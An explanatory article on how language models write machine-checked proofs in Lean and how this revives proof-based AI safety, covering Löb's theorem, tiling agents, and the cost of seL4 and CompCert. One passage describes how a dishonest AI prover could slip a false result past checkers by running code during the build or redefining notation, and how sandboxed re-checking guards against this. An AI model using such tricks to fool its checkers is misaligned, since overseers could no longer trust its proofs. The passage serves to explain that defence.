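# Language-model theorem proving and the return of proof-based AI safety

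## Machine-checked proof and two ways an AI could use it

In language-model theorem proving, a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes mathematical proofs that a separate program checks step by step. Proof-based AI safety is the older idea that people should trust a powerful AI system only as far as someone, perhaps the system itself, can prove that it will behave well. Researchers worked on this idea from the early 2000s, but it later lost favour, partly because proofs about real software took so much labour and partly because an agent that reasons by formal proof cannot prove its own reasoning sound. After 2023, language models made machine-checked proofs much easier to produce, first in contest mathematics and then in research mathematics and software, and people began discussing the old proposals again.

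### Checking a proof and searching for one

A formal theory has a precisely defined language, axioms (statements taken as given) and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A typical rule is modus ponens, which derives Q from P and "if P then Q". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* also requires the axioms to be finite in number or at least decidable, which means that a mechanical procedure, such as a computer program, can settle whether any given statement is an axiom. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. The last statement is the theorem.

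Checking such a list takes no insight. The checker applies the same narrow test to each line and then finishes. Finding a proof is harder. The philosopher Peter Suber writes in *Gödel's Proof* that a well-made theory of arithmetic has an effective test for being a proof but usually none for being a theorem. A computer could list every possible proof in order of length and test each one. It would eventually find a proof of the statement if one existed, but otherwise it would run forever. Even when a proof exists, the search can be impractically long. With ten plausible moves at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of twenty moves, while checking the right sequence takes twenty inspections.

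Software for proof has long been divided between automated provers, which search for proofs, and proof assistants, which focus on checking them. The Lean tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, notes that automated provers often sacrifice guaranteed soundness for speed. With a proof assistant, people write statements and proofs in a formal language, and the machine checks every step. Leonardo de Moura, who founded Lean, the proof assistant that most current AI provers use, had earlier created Z3, an automated solver that helped catch thousands of defects at Microsoft. According to the Lean project's June 2026 slides, Z3's proofs were too brittle for verifying whole programs, because small edits to the code broke them. This led him to start Lean in 2013 to combine the two approaches.

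### A small theorem in Lean

The following theorem is adapted from Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the tutorial:

```
theorem tiny (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := by
  apply And.intro
  exact ha
  apply And.intro
  exact hb
  exact ha
```

The first line is the statement to prove, which is that "a and b and a" holds for any two propositions `a` and `b`, given a proof `ha` of `a` and a proof `hb` of `b`. Everything after `by` is a script of commands called tactics. Each tactic either closes the current goal, the thing still to prove, or transforms it into simpler goals. `And.intro` is the rule that a proof of X and a proof of Y together make a proof of "X and Y".

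| Tactic | Goals that remain |
|---|---|
| (start) | `a ∧ b ∧ a` |
| `apply And.intro` | `a`, and `b ∧ a` |
| `exact ha` | `b ∧ a` |
| `apply And.intro` | `b`, and `a` |
| `exact hb` | `a` |
| `exact ha` | none |

The script is a recipe for a proof. The proof itself is an expression called a proof term, and the part of Lean that builds it from the script is the elaborator. Here the elaborator produces this:

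```
fun a b ha hb => ⟨ha, hb, ha⟩
```

This is a small function that takes the two propositions and their proofs and returns a bundle of three proofs in the order the statement requires. A shorter script for the same theorem yields exactly the same term, and Lean does not keep the script as part of the proof.

A function can count as a proof because Lean treats each statement as a type, like "whole number" or "text" in programming, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. The Lean tutorial explains that checking a proof then means checking that the object has the type it is claimed to have. Ordinary programming languages do something similar when they reject text where a number belongs.

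The kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects finished proofs, makes that final check. The Lean reference manual describes it as a type checker for a core language much simpler than the one people write. The kernel would reject the term `⟨ha, ha, hb⟩` for the theorem above because the second place holds a proof of `a` where the type requires a proof of `b`. In practice, the elaborator catches most such errors earlier. In the lecture slides *Lean*, de Moura (2026) gives the example of proving that 3 is odd by supplying a number k such that 3 = 2k + 1, where 1 works and 2 fails. He credits the kernel with catching the error, but the tactic that evaluates the equation actually fails before any term reaches the kernel. The kernel matters most when a faulty tactic builds a wrong term and reports success.

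This arrangement allows a language model to search for proofs. The teaching text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the central idea as untrusted proof search over a tiny trusted base. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to mean what it says. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a program of any complexity can search for a proof without enlarging the trusted base beyond the kernel, because the program has to output a term in the kernel's language. This applies when the user exports the proof and checks it separately. Someone who skips the export also trusts the parser and the elaborator, and everyone trusts the operating system and the hardware to some degree. A language-model prover is one more such search program, so it can guess and be wrong nine times in ten, as long as the checker rejects the wrong proofs.

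A small kernel is also easier to reimplement, which helps expose bugs, because if two independent checkers disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a fault. Lean's reference kernel is written in C++, and other programmers have written independent checkers, including nanoda in Rust and Lean4Lean in Lean itself. *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports that its checker can verify all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the C++ kernel.

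### Gaps and axioms

An author who has not yet found part of a proof can write `sorry` in its place. Lean issues a warning but lets work continue, so in a long project one person can use a lemma while another is still proving it. `sorry` uses an axiom, `sorryAx`, from which any statement follows.

A gap can therefore be far from the theorem that depends on it. The editor shows blue double check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, but the Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs warns that the marks appear even when an earlier lemma contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems. An ordinary mathematical proof relies on at most three. One makes logically equivalent propositions equal, one picks an element from any collection known to be non-empty, and one makes related objects equal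 when a mathematician groups them into classes. If `sorryAx` appears in the list, the proof or something it depends on is incomplete.

Any other axiom in the list is worth checking. *Axioms*, another chapter of Lean's manual, declares as an axiom that the false proposition is true, then proves 2 = 5 in one line. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, because the conclusion follows from the axiom. Lean cannot check that a new axiom is consistent with the others, so a person must read the list. Some proofs also run a long calculation in compiled code because the kernel would be too slow. This adds an axiom to the list, which shows that the reader is trusting the compiler as well.

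### Proving something about a program

Formal verification is proving that a program or system meets its specification, the formal statement of what it is supposed to do. De Moura's slides contain a program small enough to verify by hand. It reverses a list, and two equations define it:

```
reverse []        = []
reverse (x :: xs) = reverse xs ++ [x]
```

Here `[]` is the empty list, `x :: xs` is a list with first element `x` and remainder `xs`, and `++` joins two lists end to end. To reverse a non-empty list, the program reverses the remainder and puts the first element last. Running it on `[1, 2, 3]` gives `[3, 2, 1]`, which is a test, and it covers one list out of infinitely many. A specification can cover all of them:

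```
reverse (xs ++ ys) = reverse ys ++ reverse xs
```

The proof is by induction on `xs`. If `xs` is empty, both sides are `reverse ys`. Now suppose the equation holds for `xs`, and add an element `x` to the front. The left side becomes `reverse (xs ++ ys) ++ [x]` by the program's second equation. This equals `reverse ys ++ reverse xs ++ [x]` by our assumption, and the last two pieces are `reverse (x :: xs)` by definition. So the equation also holds for the longer list, and therefore for lists of every length. The proof takes a few lines in Lean, and the kernel checks it like any other proof.

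However, a program that ignored its input and always returned the empty list would also satisfy the specification, since both sides would be empty. The original proof would not have revealed this problem. Adding the requirement `reverse [x] = [x]` fixes it. Together, the two requirements give `reverse (x :: xs) = reverse xs ++ [x]`, and they force the reverse of the empty list to be empty, because only the empty list equals itself joined to itself. Those are the program's two defining equations, so no wrong program can satisfy both requirements.

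A proof establishes only the statement that someone wrote, and that statement is about a mathematical model of the program. The front page of the Lean website claims that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". The same page shows a verified binary search, which looks up a number in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range, but the theorem proved there is only that if the array is sorted and the routine reports that the number is absent, then the number is absent from the range searched. The theorem does not cover unsorted arrays or the positions that the routine returns when it reports finding the number.

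Larger programs have the same limits. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The theorem on De Moura's slide assumes data smaller than one gibibyte, though he presents it as proof "for every possible input". It is about the Lean translation, so it gives no direct assurance about the C code that other software runs. It also doesn't require the program to make files smaller, since a program that returned its input unchanged could satisfy the same equation.

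Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is open about the gap between model and product in Cedar, its language for deciding who may access what. Its engineers prove properties of a model written in Lean, run a separate production version written in Rust, and compare the two with about 100 million random tests every night, according to further slides from May 2026, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*. The proofs cover the model, and the tests check that the running code matches it. Other teams translate the production code itself into Lean, which reduces the gap, though what they prove may still be narrow. The same slides describe how Jonathan Protzenko of Google proved that one array access in an image decoder always stays within bounds. This rules out one kind of memory error at that point in the code, but the decoder could still produce the wrong picture.

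### Checking from outside and reasoning from within

There are two quite different ways to bring proof to bear on an AI.

In outside checking, people use proof to examine what an AI produces. Someone writes a statement, such as a mathematical conjecture or the specification of a program. The AI returns a proof, or a program with a proof attached, and a checker accepts or rejects it. The person does not have to trust the AI or follow the argument. The AI does the hard search for a proof, while the person handles the easy check and is responsible for getting the statement right. Language models can now help draft formal statements from ordinary language, but de Moura still considers it a human job to read the specification and confirm that it is the intended one.

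Checking a proof takes more care when the prover may be dishonest than when it is only careless. A Lean file can run arbitrary code while the computer builds it, and it can redefine notation so that a statement looks like a different one. The Lean manual therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code. Its strictest procedure uses a tool called comparator. The person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. The tool builds the AI's submission inside a sandbox, exports the proof term, replays it outside the sandbox through the kernel, an independent checker, or both, and confirms that the theorem proved matches the one in the trusted file. The manual reserves this procedure for high-risk settings and names "unaligned AI" as one of them. The procedure still assumes that the logic is sound, that the tool and the sandbox work, that no single bug affects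 all the checkers used, and that the trusted statement means what its author intended. The assumption about bugs matters because people found faults in proof checkers in 2026.

In the other use, the AI itself takes an action only after finding a proof, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe. This rule also covers decisions to build a successor or rewrite its own code. If the successor would also act on whatever it can prove safe in T, the agent cannot inspect those proofs in advance, because the successor has not found them yet. The agent therefore needs a general assurance that whatever T proves safe really is safe.

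A person who checks proofs from outside T can hold an assurance like this without deriving it in T. She believes what the checker accepts because she trusts the checker and accepts T's axioms. An agent whose every belief must come from a proof in T would have to prove the assurance in T. But Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, shows that a consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the theory proves it.

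The labour of finding proofs therefore affects the two uses very differently. For decades it was the main practical obstacle for people checking software from outside, and a better search program reduces it. The agent in the example needs a proof that does not exist in T, so a faster search will not find it.

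## 2003–2016: agents that prove their successors safe, and Löb's theorem

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) gave it an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher that runs alongside. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever is known about its environment, and a utility function that measures its success over the rest of its life as a number. The searcher tries pairs of a rewrite and a proof until it proves that switching to the new code now gives higher utility than leaving the present code running. The machine then switches to the new code, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. Assuming the axioms are consistent, Schmidhuber argues that a proved switch is also better than waiting for a better rewrite, because the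 utility of leaving the present code running already takes into account any rewrite it might find later. He accepts that the machine must pass over improvements it cannot prove useful, and adds that humans could not do much about those either.

Schmidhuber proved his optimality theorem about the machine from outside it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, asked how much such a machine could prove about a successor that also acts on proofs. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and his collaborator Marcello Herreshoff had earlier drawn a proof of Löb's theorem as a cartoon, *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem*. When introducing it, Yudkowsky remarked in passing that self-modifying AIs might have trouble trusting a proof system just like their own. By 2011 this problem was the main subject of his talk at the Singularity Summit, according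 to the web post *AI reflection problem*. He and Herreshoff formally described it in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent tiles if it approves successors built on the same principles as itself, and they approve their own successors in turn, like identical tiles spreading across a floor.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs. This takes surprisingly little, because a number can encode any proof. "There is a proof of P in T" then becomes a statement about numbers, written □P. The reflection schema is the collection of all statements of the form □P → P, one for each P: if T proves it, it is true. Anyone who accepts T's axioms will find every one of these obvious. Martin Löb showed that T itself can prove very few of them:

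```
If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.
```

So T can prove "if I can prove P, then P" only for statements it can prove anyway.

The Open Logic Project's textbook introduces the proof with an argument that Santa Claus exists. Let X be the sentence "if X is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose X is true. Then what it says holds, and since we supposed X is true, Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if X is true, Santa Claus exists. That is what X says, so X is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

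Formal theories escape this paradox because they cannot define truth for their own sentences. They can define provability, though, and Löb's proof runs the same argument with "provable" in place of "true". It uses three facts about □:

- If T proves P, then T proves □P, because T can check a given proof by calculation.
- T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
- T proves □P → □□P, which is the first fact stated inside T.

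We can use Gödel's technique for self-referring sentences to build a sentence X that T proves equivalent to □X → P. Now suppose T proves □P → P.

1. T proves X → (□X → P), by the construction of X.
2. By the first two facts, T proves □X → (□□X → □P).
3. T also proves □X → □□X, so it proves □X → □P.
4. T proves □P → P by assumption, so it proves □X → P.
5. That last statement is equivalent to X, so T proves X.
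6. T therefore proves □X, and by step 4 it proves P.

If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T does not prove 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if T is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A consistent T therefore cannot prove every instance of the reflection schema.

### Deriving the obstacle

Suppose an agent A runs a chemical plant, and its goal G is that the plant never releases toxic gas. The theory T includes axioms about the plant. A takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action leads to G, and otherwise it does nothing, which T proves to be safe. A is considering handing the plant over to a faster agent B, which follows the same rule with the same theory and goal.

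1. To build B, A needs a proof in T that building B leads to G.
2. A can read B's code. From the code, T proves that if B takes an action b, then there is a proof in T that b leads to G. In symbols, if B does b, then □(b → G).
3. A needs to conclude that b really does lead to G, for every b that B might choose.
4. Going from □(b → G) to b → G requires an instance of the reflection schema.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves that instance only if T already proves b → G. To cover every action open to B, T would have to prove that every one of them is safe, including opening the vent on a full tank.

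A therefore cannot approve B by this argument. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

The result is strange because, assuming that T's axioms are true, B would never open the vent. Opening it releases gas, so no proof in T shows that it is safe. But T cannot prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof in T that some statement is unprovable would also prove that T is consistent. For all A can establish, T might be inconsistent, and B might find a contradiction and use it to "prove" that opening the vent is safe. A runs the same risk whenever it acts on one of its own proofs. It does so because its rule tells it to act on proofs, but it cannot prove that the rule is safe.

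The derivation assumes that both agents act only on proofs in T, that T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, and that A can read B's code. None of these assumptions concerns how hard proofs are to find, so a device that instantly proved any theorem of T would not help A.

The obstacle blocks one general argument, but A might still be able to approve B another way. If B could take only a few actions, A could try to prove each one safe before building B. If the vent had a physical lock, T might prove that nothing B does can release gas. Faster proof search would help in both cases.

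### The same problem with uncertain outcomes

An agent that demands certainty about its goal is unrealistic, so it is natural to wonder whether the obstacle comes from that demand. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derived it again for an agent that deals in expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Their agent has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for every observation. It also has a "suggester", a clever component that nobody fully trusts. After an observation o, the suggester can propose an action a together with a proof in T of this inequality:

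```
EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))
```

The agent checks the proof, then takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and uses the fallback if it is not. A language-model prover and Lean's kernel divide the work in much the same way. An outside observer who believes that the theorems of T are true can easily see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback.

Suppose the agent wants to rewrite itself into a new version with its own suggester and its own fallback. Fallenstein and Soares break the justification into three claims:

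- The expected utility of the rewrite is an average over what the new version might observe and do next, with a term for the chance that something outside interferes with its workings.
- If the new version only ever used its fallback, the result would be at least as good as under the old fallback.
- Whatever the new version actually does is at least as good as its own fallback.

The first two claims depend on the environment, and the derivation assumes that T proves them. The third is the one people could easily verify from outside for the original agent. The agent can begin the same argument, since the new version either uses its fallback or has a proof in T that its action is at least as good. But to finish, it needs T to prove the relevant instances of the reflection schema. If T did, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every available action is at least as good as the new fallback,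 which would make that fallback the worst policy there is.

The Gödel machine has nearly the same design, and its fallback is to carry on as a Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it meets the obstacle whenever it considers new code that uses the same theory. They also conclude that it cannot prove any action strictly better than carrying on, which it must do before switching. The machine cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, carrying on might lead the machine to accept a bogus proof for some action, and that action could happen to be the best possible one.

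That conclusion seems too broad. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine would earn the most reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial software is still in a long, unrewarding set-up phase. Switching to the lever now is better than any course that wastes even one step first, whatever the machine might later accept as a proof. The difficulty arises when the value of carrying on depends on the quality of proofs the machine has not found yet.

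### Successors that are hard to predict

If A could predict everything B would do, it could check each action and would not need the reflection schema. But B would then be of little use, because people build a more capable successor to find plans that they, or the present system, would miss. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. The name refers to Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found that he could not write convincing characters much more intelligent than himself.

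The entry *Vingean reflection* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this work appeared, illustrates the idea with a chess player who decides to think for another minute. She cannot predict what she will think, or she would not need to think it. She can still expect the thinking to be useful because it will be aimed at winning, and she would stop if she thought it would be aimed at losing. The entry calls an agent reflectively stable if it thinks the way it wants to think.

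The agent in the plant example likewise knows what its successor, B, will aim for and what standard of proof B will apply, but not which actions B will choose. Reflection is the natural way to turn that knowledge into confidence in B, which is why MIRI treated the obstacle as a basic problem for self-improving AI.

### The procrastination paradox

Adding a theory's own reflection schema to its axioms does not solve the problem. The diagonal lemma, Gödel's technique for self-reference, makes it possible to construct such a theory, but the theory proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

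Fallenstein and Soares use an example with a button to show that the trouble is more than a technicality of formal logic. An agent wants the button pressed at some point and does not care when. It can press now, or wait and face exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. The agent reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

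This is the procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in a 2013 report. In the expected-utility model, pressing has utility 1, waiting has whatever utility the same agent gets at the next step, and the fallback is to press. With the reflection schema, the agent can prove that its future self will do at least as well as the fallback, and therefore that waiting has utility at least 1. A suggester can then justify waiting forever.

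An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot complete this proof, so it falls back on pressing the button, which is what we want. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the obstacle as the way ZFC avoids the paradox, and they warn that any repair must not bring the paradox back. A repair has to let an agent rely on its successors without letting every generation leave the work to the next.

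### Three repairs and their prices

The simplest repair is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the reflection schema for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ proves that whatever T₆ proves is true. The successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. These theories are all consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite set.

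The agent can justify only seven rewrites in this way before it reaches T₀, where it can justify no more. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ would just postpone the problem. Logicians can continue the numbering past all the finite numbers with infinite ordinals, but any descending sequence of ordinals still ends after finitely many steps. The arrangement is also somewhat perverse, since each generation is supposed to be more capable than the last but has to reason from weaker axioms. A later agent could not establish in general that its ancestors' theorems are true, and would have to prove them again from its own axioms where it could.

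Another approach is a chain of theories with no bottom, which mathematicians call non-well-founded. T₀ proves the reflection schema for T₁, T₁ proves it for T₂, and so on forever. Yudkowsky's report on procrastination presents a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about such chains. If every theory in the chain proves the full schema for the next one, none of the theories is true of the ordinary whole numbers, even if all of them are consistent. The button example shows how this can happen. At every step, the agent's theory proves that the button will be pressed at some later step, but it never is. No particular step contradicts the prediction, because it doesn't specify when the button will be pressed.

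Fallenstein found a chain of true theories by applying reflection only to statements of the form "for every number ℓ, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. An example is "for every ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world up to time ℓ". The restriction excludes "the button gets pressed at some time", because that statement gives no limit on how long to look.

In one way of building such a chain, Tₙ is ordinary arithmetic plus one axiom, which states that if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then every statement of the permitted form provable in Tₙ₊₁ is true. If ZFC is consistent, no number encodes such a proof, and Tₙ can prove this for its own n by calculation. It therefore proves the restricted schema for Tₙ₊₁. Each theory needs to prove this for only one number, so none has to prove that ZFC is consistent.

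This allows any number of rewrites, and the restriction is less severe than it looks. Fallenstein and Soares apply the method to an agent that adds up utility over infinitely many time steps, with later steps counting for less. Each step's utility lies between 0 and 1, and the weights have a finite total, which limits how much later steps can add. The comparison of two infinite sums can therefore be restated as a claim about every pair of cut-off points. A computer can check each pair, so the claim has the permitted form, provided that the utilities, the weights and their total are computable rational numbers. The agent still cannot use the same theory as its successor, and it cannot rely on reflection for open-ended goals like the button.

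Fallenstein's other idea, which the tiling paper calls parametric polymorphism, does let every generation use the same theory. The name comes from programming, where it describes code that works for any type of data. In a simple version, the theory has an extra symbol K that stands for some unspecified whole number, and this additional axiom for every formula φ:

```
If K > 0 and T proves φ(K), then φ(K − 1).
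```

The agents in the chemical plant now act only on proofs that there will be no release within the next K steps. Suppose B takes over one step after A builds it. A knows that B will act only if T proves B's action safe for K steps from that point. By the axiom, A can conclude that the action is safe for K − 1 steps from that point, which is until K steps after A builds B. So if nothing goes wrong during the handover, A can approve B, and B can approve its own successor by the same argument.

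We can see from outside T that the new axiom is true whichever number K stands for. If K is 0, the axiom is trivially true. If all the axioms are true when K is n, then everything T proves is true when K is n, which is what the new axiom means when K is n + 1. The agents' proofs therefore hold for every value of K, and the plant is safe for any number of steps.

The agents cannot draw this conclusion themselves. If T proved that K is greater than 0, it would also prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. So A proves that the plant is safe for K steps but cannot prove that K is at least 1. Also, if another program using the same theory proves something about K today, A can accept it only for K − 1. A can therefore approve a successor that starts one step later, but cannot rely on a program that is running now.

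### From proof to probability

Fallenstein and Soares end their 2014 paper by calling a fully satisfying solution an open problem. They concede that an agent that reasons about its environment through formal logic is unrealistic, but defend the approach on the grounds that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code and that similar problems would probably appear in other frameworks.

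By 2016, however, the most impressive AI systems were neural networks, which learn from data and have no list of axioms or rule about acting on proofs. MIRI published a second research agenda that year for machine-learning systems. Some people sympathetic to the earlier work also continued to doubt that it should be a priority. In a comment on *seeking collaborators*, a 2024 appeal for help with tiling research, one reader agreed that the obstacle matters for an AI that improves itself to superintelligence, but preferred research that assumes a "fixed meta level". This is a part of the learning algorithm that the AI never rewrites, and assuming it would avoid much of the difficulty.

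Work on self-trust also moved from proof to probability. Paul Christiano had proposed a probabilistic way around Löb's theorem in 2013, which Yudkowsky introduced in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, but Fallenstein showed the following year that it runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *Logical Induction*, which describes an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Such an algorithm trusts its future self in roughly this sense: on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 percent, it gives the statement a probability of at least about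 90 percent now. It does not need a proof that its later beliefs are true, so Löb's theorem does not rule out this kind of trust. But the algorithm only forms beliefs, and an agent also has to decide which successors to build. This proved difficult too, and a June 2018 post listed under *tiling agents* on LessWrong is titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

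## 2009–2023: what verified software cost, and the competitiveness objection

For people outside AI safety who verified software, the obstacle was the labour of writing proofs by hand rather than Löb's theorem. The verification of an operating-system core called seL4 and a compiler called CompCert became the usual evidence of how much effort this took. Both teams published accounts of their work in 2009.

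### What seL4 and CompCert cost

A microkernel is the core of an operating system, cut down to the functions that need unrestricted access to the hardware. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) A fault in a microkernel can undermine every program that runs on it. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed to be the first proof that a complete, general-purpose microkernel does exactly what its specification requires.

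The team worked in the proof assistant Isabelle with three descriptions of the same system. The abstract specification describes the effect of each request a program can make, but not how the system achieves it. A more detailed version adds the data structures and algorithms. The third is the C code that runs. The team proved that the C code does only what the detailed version allows, and that the detailed version does only what the abstract specification allows. So the C code never crashes, never gets stuck in a loop and never departs from the abstract specification, provided the compiler, the hardware and a few unverified pieces of code work correctly.

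Most of the labour went into invariants, which are statements that must hold before and after every request. For example, in a list whose elements point both forwards and backwards, each backward pointer must lead to the previous element. Unrelated code could break this invariant by writing to the wrong address, so the team had to prove that every microkernel operation preserves it. They proved more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on one another.

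Second-hand accounts of the project disagree about its size. Klein and colleagues count 8,700 lines of C, though some accounts give 8,500, and 600 lines of assembly. The two proofs linking the three descriptions are 110,000 and 55,000 lines long, a total of 165,000. The often-quoted figure of 200,000 also includes the general framework, libraries and automatically generated proofs. Another 2009 paper, Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone's *Experience Report*, puts the proof at more than 150,000 lines.

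The proof of the seL4 microkernel took about 20 person-years, which some accounts misreport as 20 calendar years. Nine of those person-years went into tools, libraries and other groundwork, and 11 into the seL4 proof itself. Designing and writing the microkernel took only 2.2 person-years. The research group's *Proof Statistics* web page gives a total of about 25 person-years, but this includes design, documentation and programming as well as proof.

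At 220 working days a year, 20 person-years is about half a day of proof work per line of C. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the same figure and 23 lines of proof per line of code (200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C). Excluding the groundwork, the figures fall to a little over a quarter of a day and 19 lines of proof. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new microkernel to take 6 person-years.

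CompCert addressed a gap in the seL4 proof, which did not cover the compiler. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can introduce errors into a program that has been proved correct. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, with a proof in the assistant Coq (now called Rocq) that the translated program behaves like the original. The theorem assumes that the original never does anything undefined, such as reading outside an array, and it allows the compiler to give up and report an error. Leroy notes that a compiler that always gave up would satisfy the theorem, so he relied on testing to show that CompCert was useful.

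Leroy wrote most of the compiler in Coq's own programming language, which let him reason about the code directly, whereas the seL4 team first had to give C a precise meaning inside Isabelle. A processor has only a few registers, the fast storage slots that hold the values it is working on, so the compiler must decide which values share one. Leroy left the algorithm for this difficult step unproved and verified a small checker instead. An unverified program proposes an assignment, and the checker confirms that no two values needed at the same time have the same register.

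The development is 42,000 lines of Coq and took about 3 person-years. The compiler is 14 percent of those lines, definitions of the programming languages are 10 percent, and the proof is 76 percent.

| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8,700 (C) | about 5,900 (Coq) |
| Lines of proof | 165,000, or 200,000 with groundwork | about 32,000 |
| Proof lines per line of code | 19, or 23 with groundwork | about 5.4 |
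| Labour | 20 person-years, for the proof | 3 person-years, for everything |
| Labour per line of code | half a day | about a ninth of a day |

The comparison is rough. A line of Coq usually does more than a line of C. CompCert uses textbook methods from the early 1990s, while the seL4 team was also developing new verification tools. CompCert also grew from 50,000 lines and 4 person-years in Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) to about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years by 2018, according to lecture slides from the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*.

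The labour produced unusually reliable software. Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in seL4's C code before its verification began in earnest, and the proof work uncovered another 144. The seL4 project's website quotes a study in which researchers tested compilers on randomly generated programs. As of early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which they had found no case of wrong output code, despite spending about six years of processor time looking for one.

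Few others followed. Klein's talk *Proof Engineering* (2016) listed a growing number of verified systems but described the field as still far from mainstream and too expensive, with projects taking several person-years or person-decades. People who could do the work were also scarce. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an essay from the formal methods company Galois, describes the usual approach as years of tedious work by very clever people, which is too expensive for all but a very few projects. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, recalls a colleague in formal methods telling him to change field if he wanted to have any impact. He eventually moved to randomised testing, which found bugs in programs with millions of lines of code.

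### The competitiveness objection

Competition gave AI developers another reason to avoid expensive methods. Paul Christiano, who had earlier proposed the probabilistic way around Löb's theorem, made this concern central to his work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human interests. He pointed out in 2017 that a developer can easily avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so the important question is how much the developer has to give up. The competitiveness objection is that if safe systems are much costlier or weaker, the most capable systems will by default come from whoever accepts the greatest risk.

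People often call the extra cost an alignment tax. The forum wiki entry *alignment tax* defines it as the additional cost of aligned AI relative to unaligned AI, and credits Christiano with distinguishing between finding ways to pay the tax, for instance by coordinating so that everyone pays, and reducing it. markovial and Dakara describe the extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment removes all of the system's usefulness.

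Christiano set a demanding standard for success. If C is the cost of building and running an AI system, and A(C) is the extra cost of aligning it, he wanted this:

```
A(C) / C → 0   as AI systems become more powerful
```

He accepted that society would give up something for safety. He aimed for a very low tax because a higher one makes coordination harder, and because it is hard to predict how uncompetitive a method with a high tax will be.

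Hand-made proof fell far short of this standard. Even by the seL4 team's optimistic estimate, proof would take 6 of the 8 person-years needed for a second microkernel. The ratio in Christiano's standard could be higher still for larger systems. Donaldson cites a study of the seL4 proofs and other large verification projects, which suggests that proof size grows with the square of statement size, so a statement twice as long would need a proof about four times as long. Engineers can limit this growth by dividing a system into parts with simple connections between them, but members of the seL4 project reported that the connections are rarely small or stable.

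Christiano was making a general argument about safety methods, and he did not dismiss formal verification. In 2018 he listed it among three approaches that might prevent an AI from failing catastrophically. The case against designs that depend on proof combines his argument about competition with other doubts, and it rests on four separate claims:

- Proofs take too much skilled labour.
- Verified systems fall behind unverified ones.
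- Nobody can write a specification for open-ended behaviour.
- Learned systems have no structure that people can prove things about.

### Falling behind

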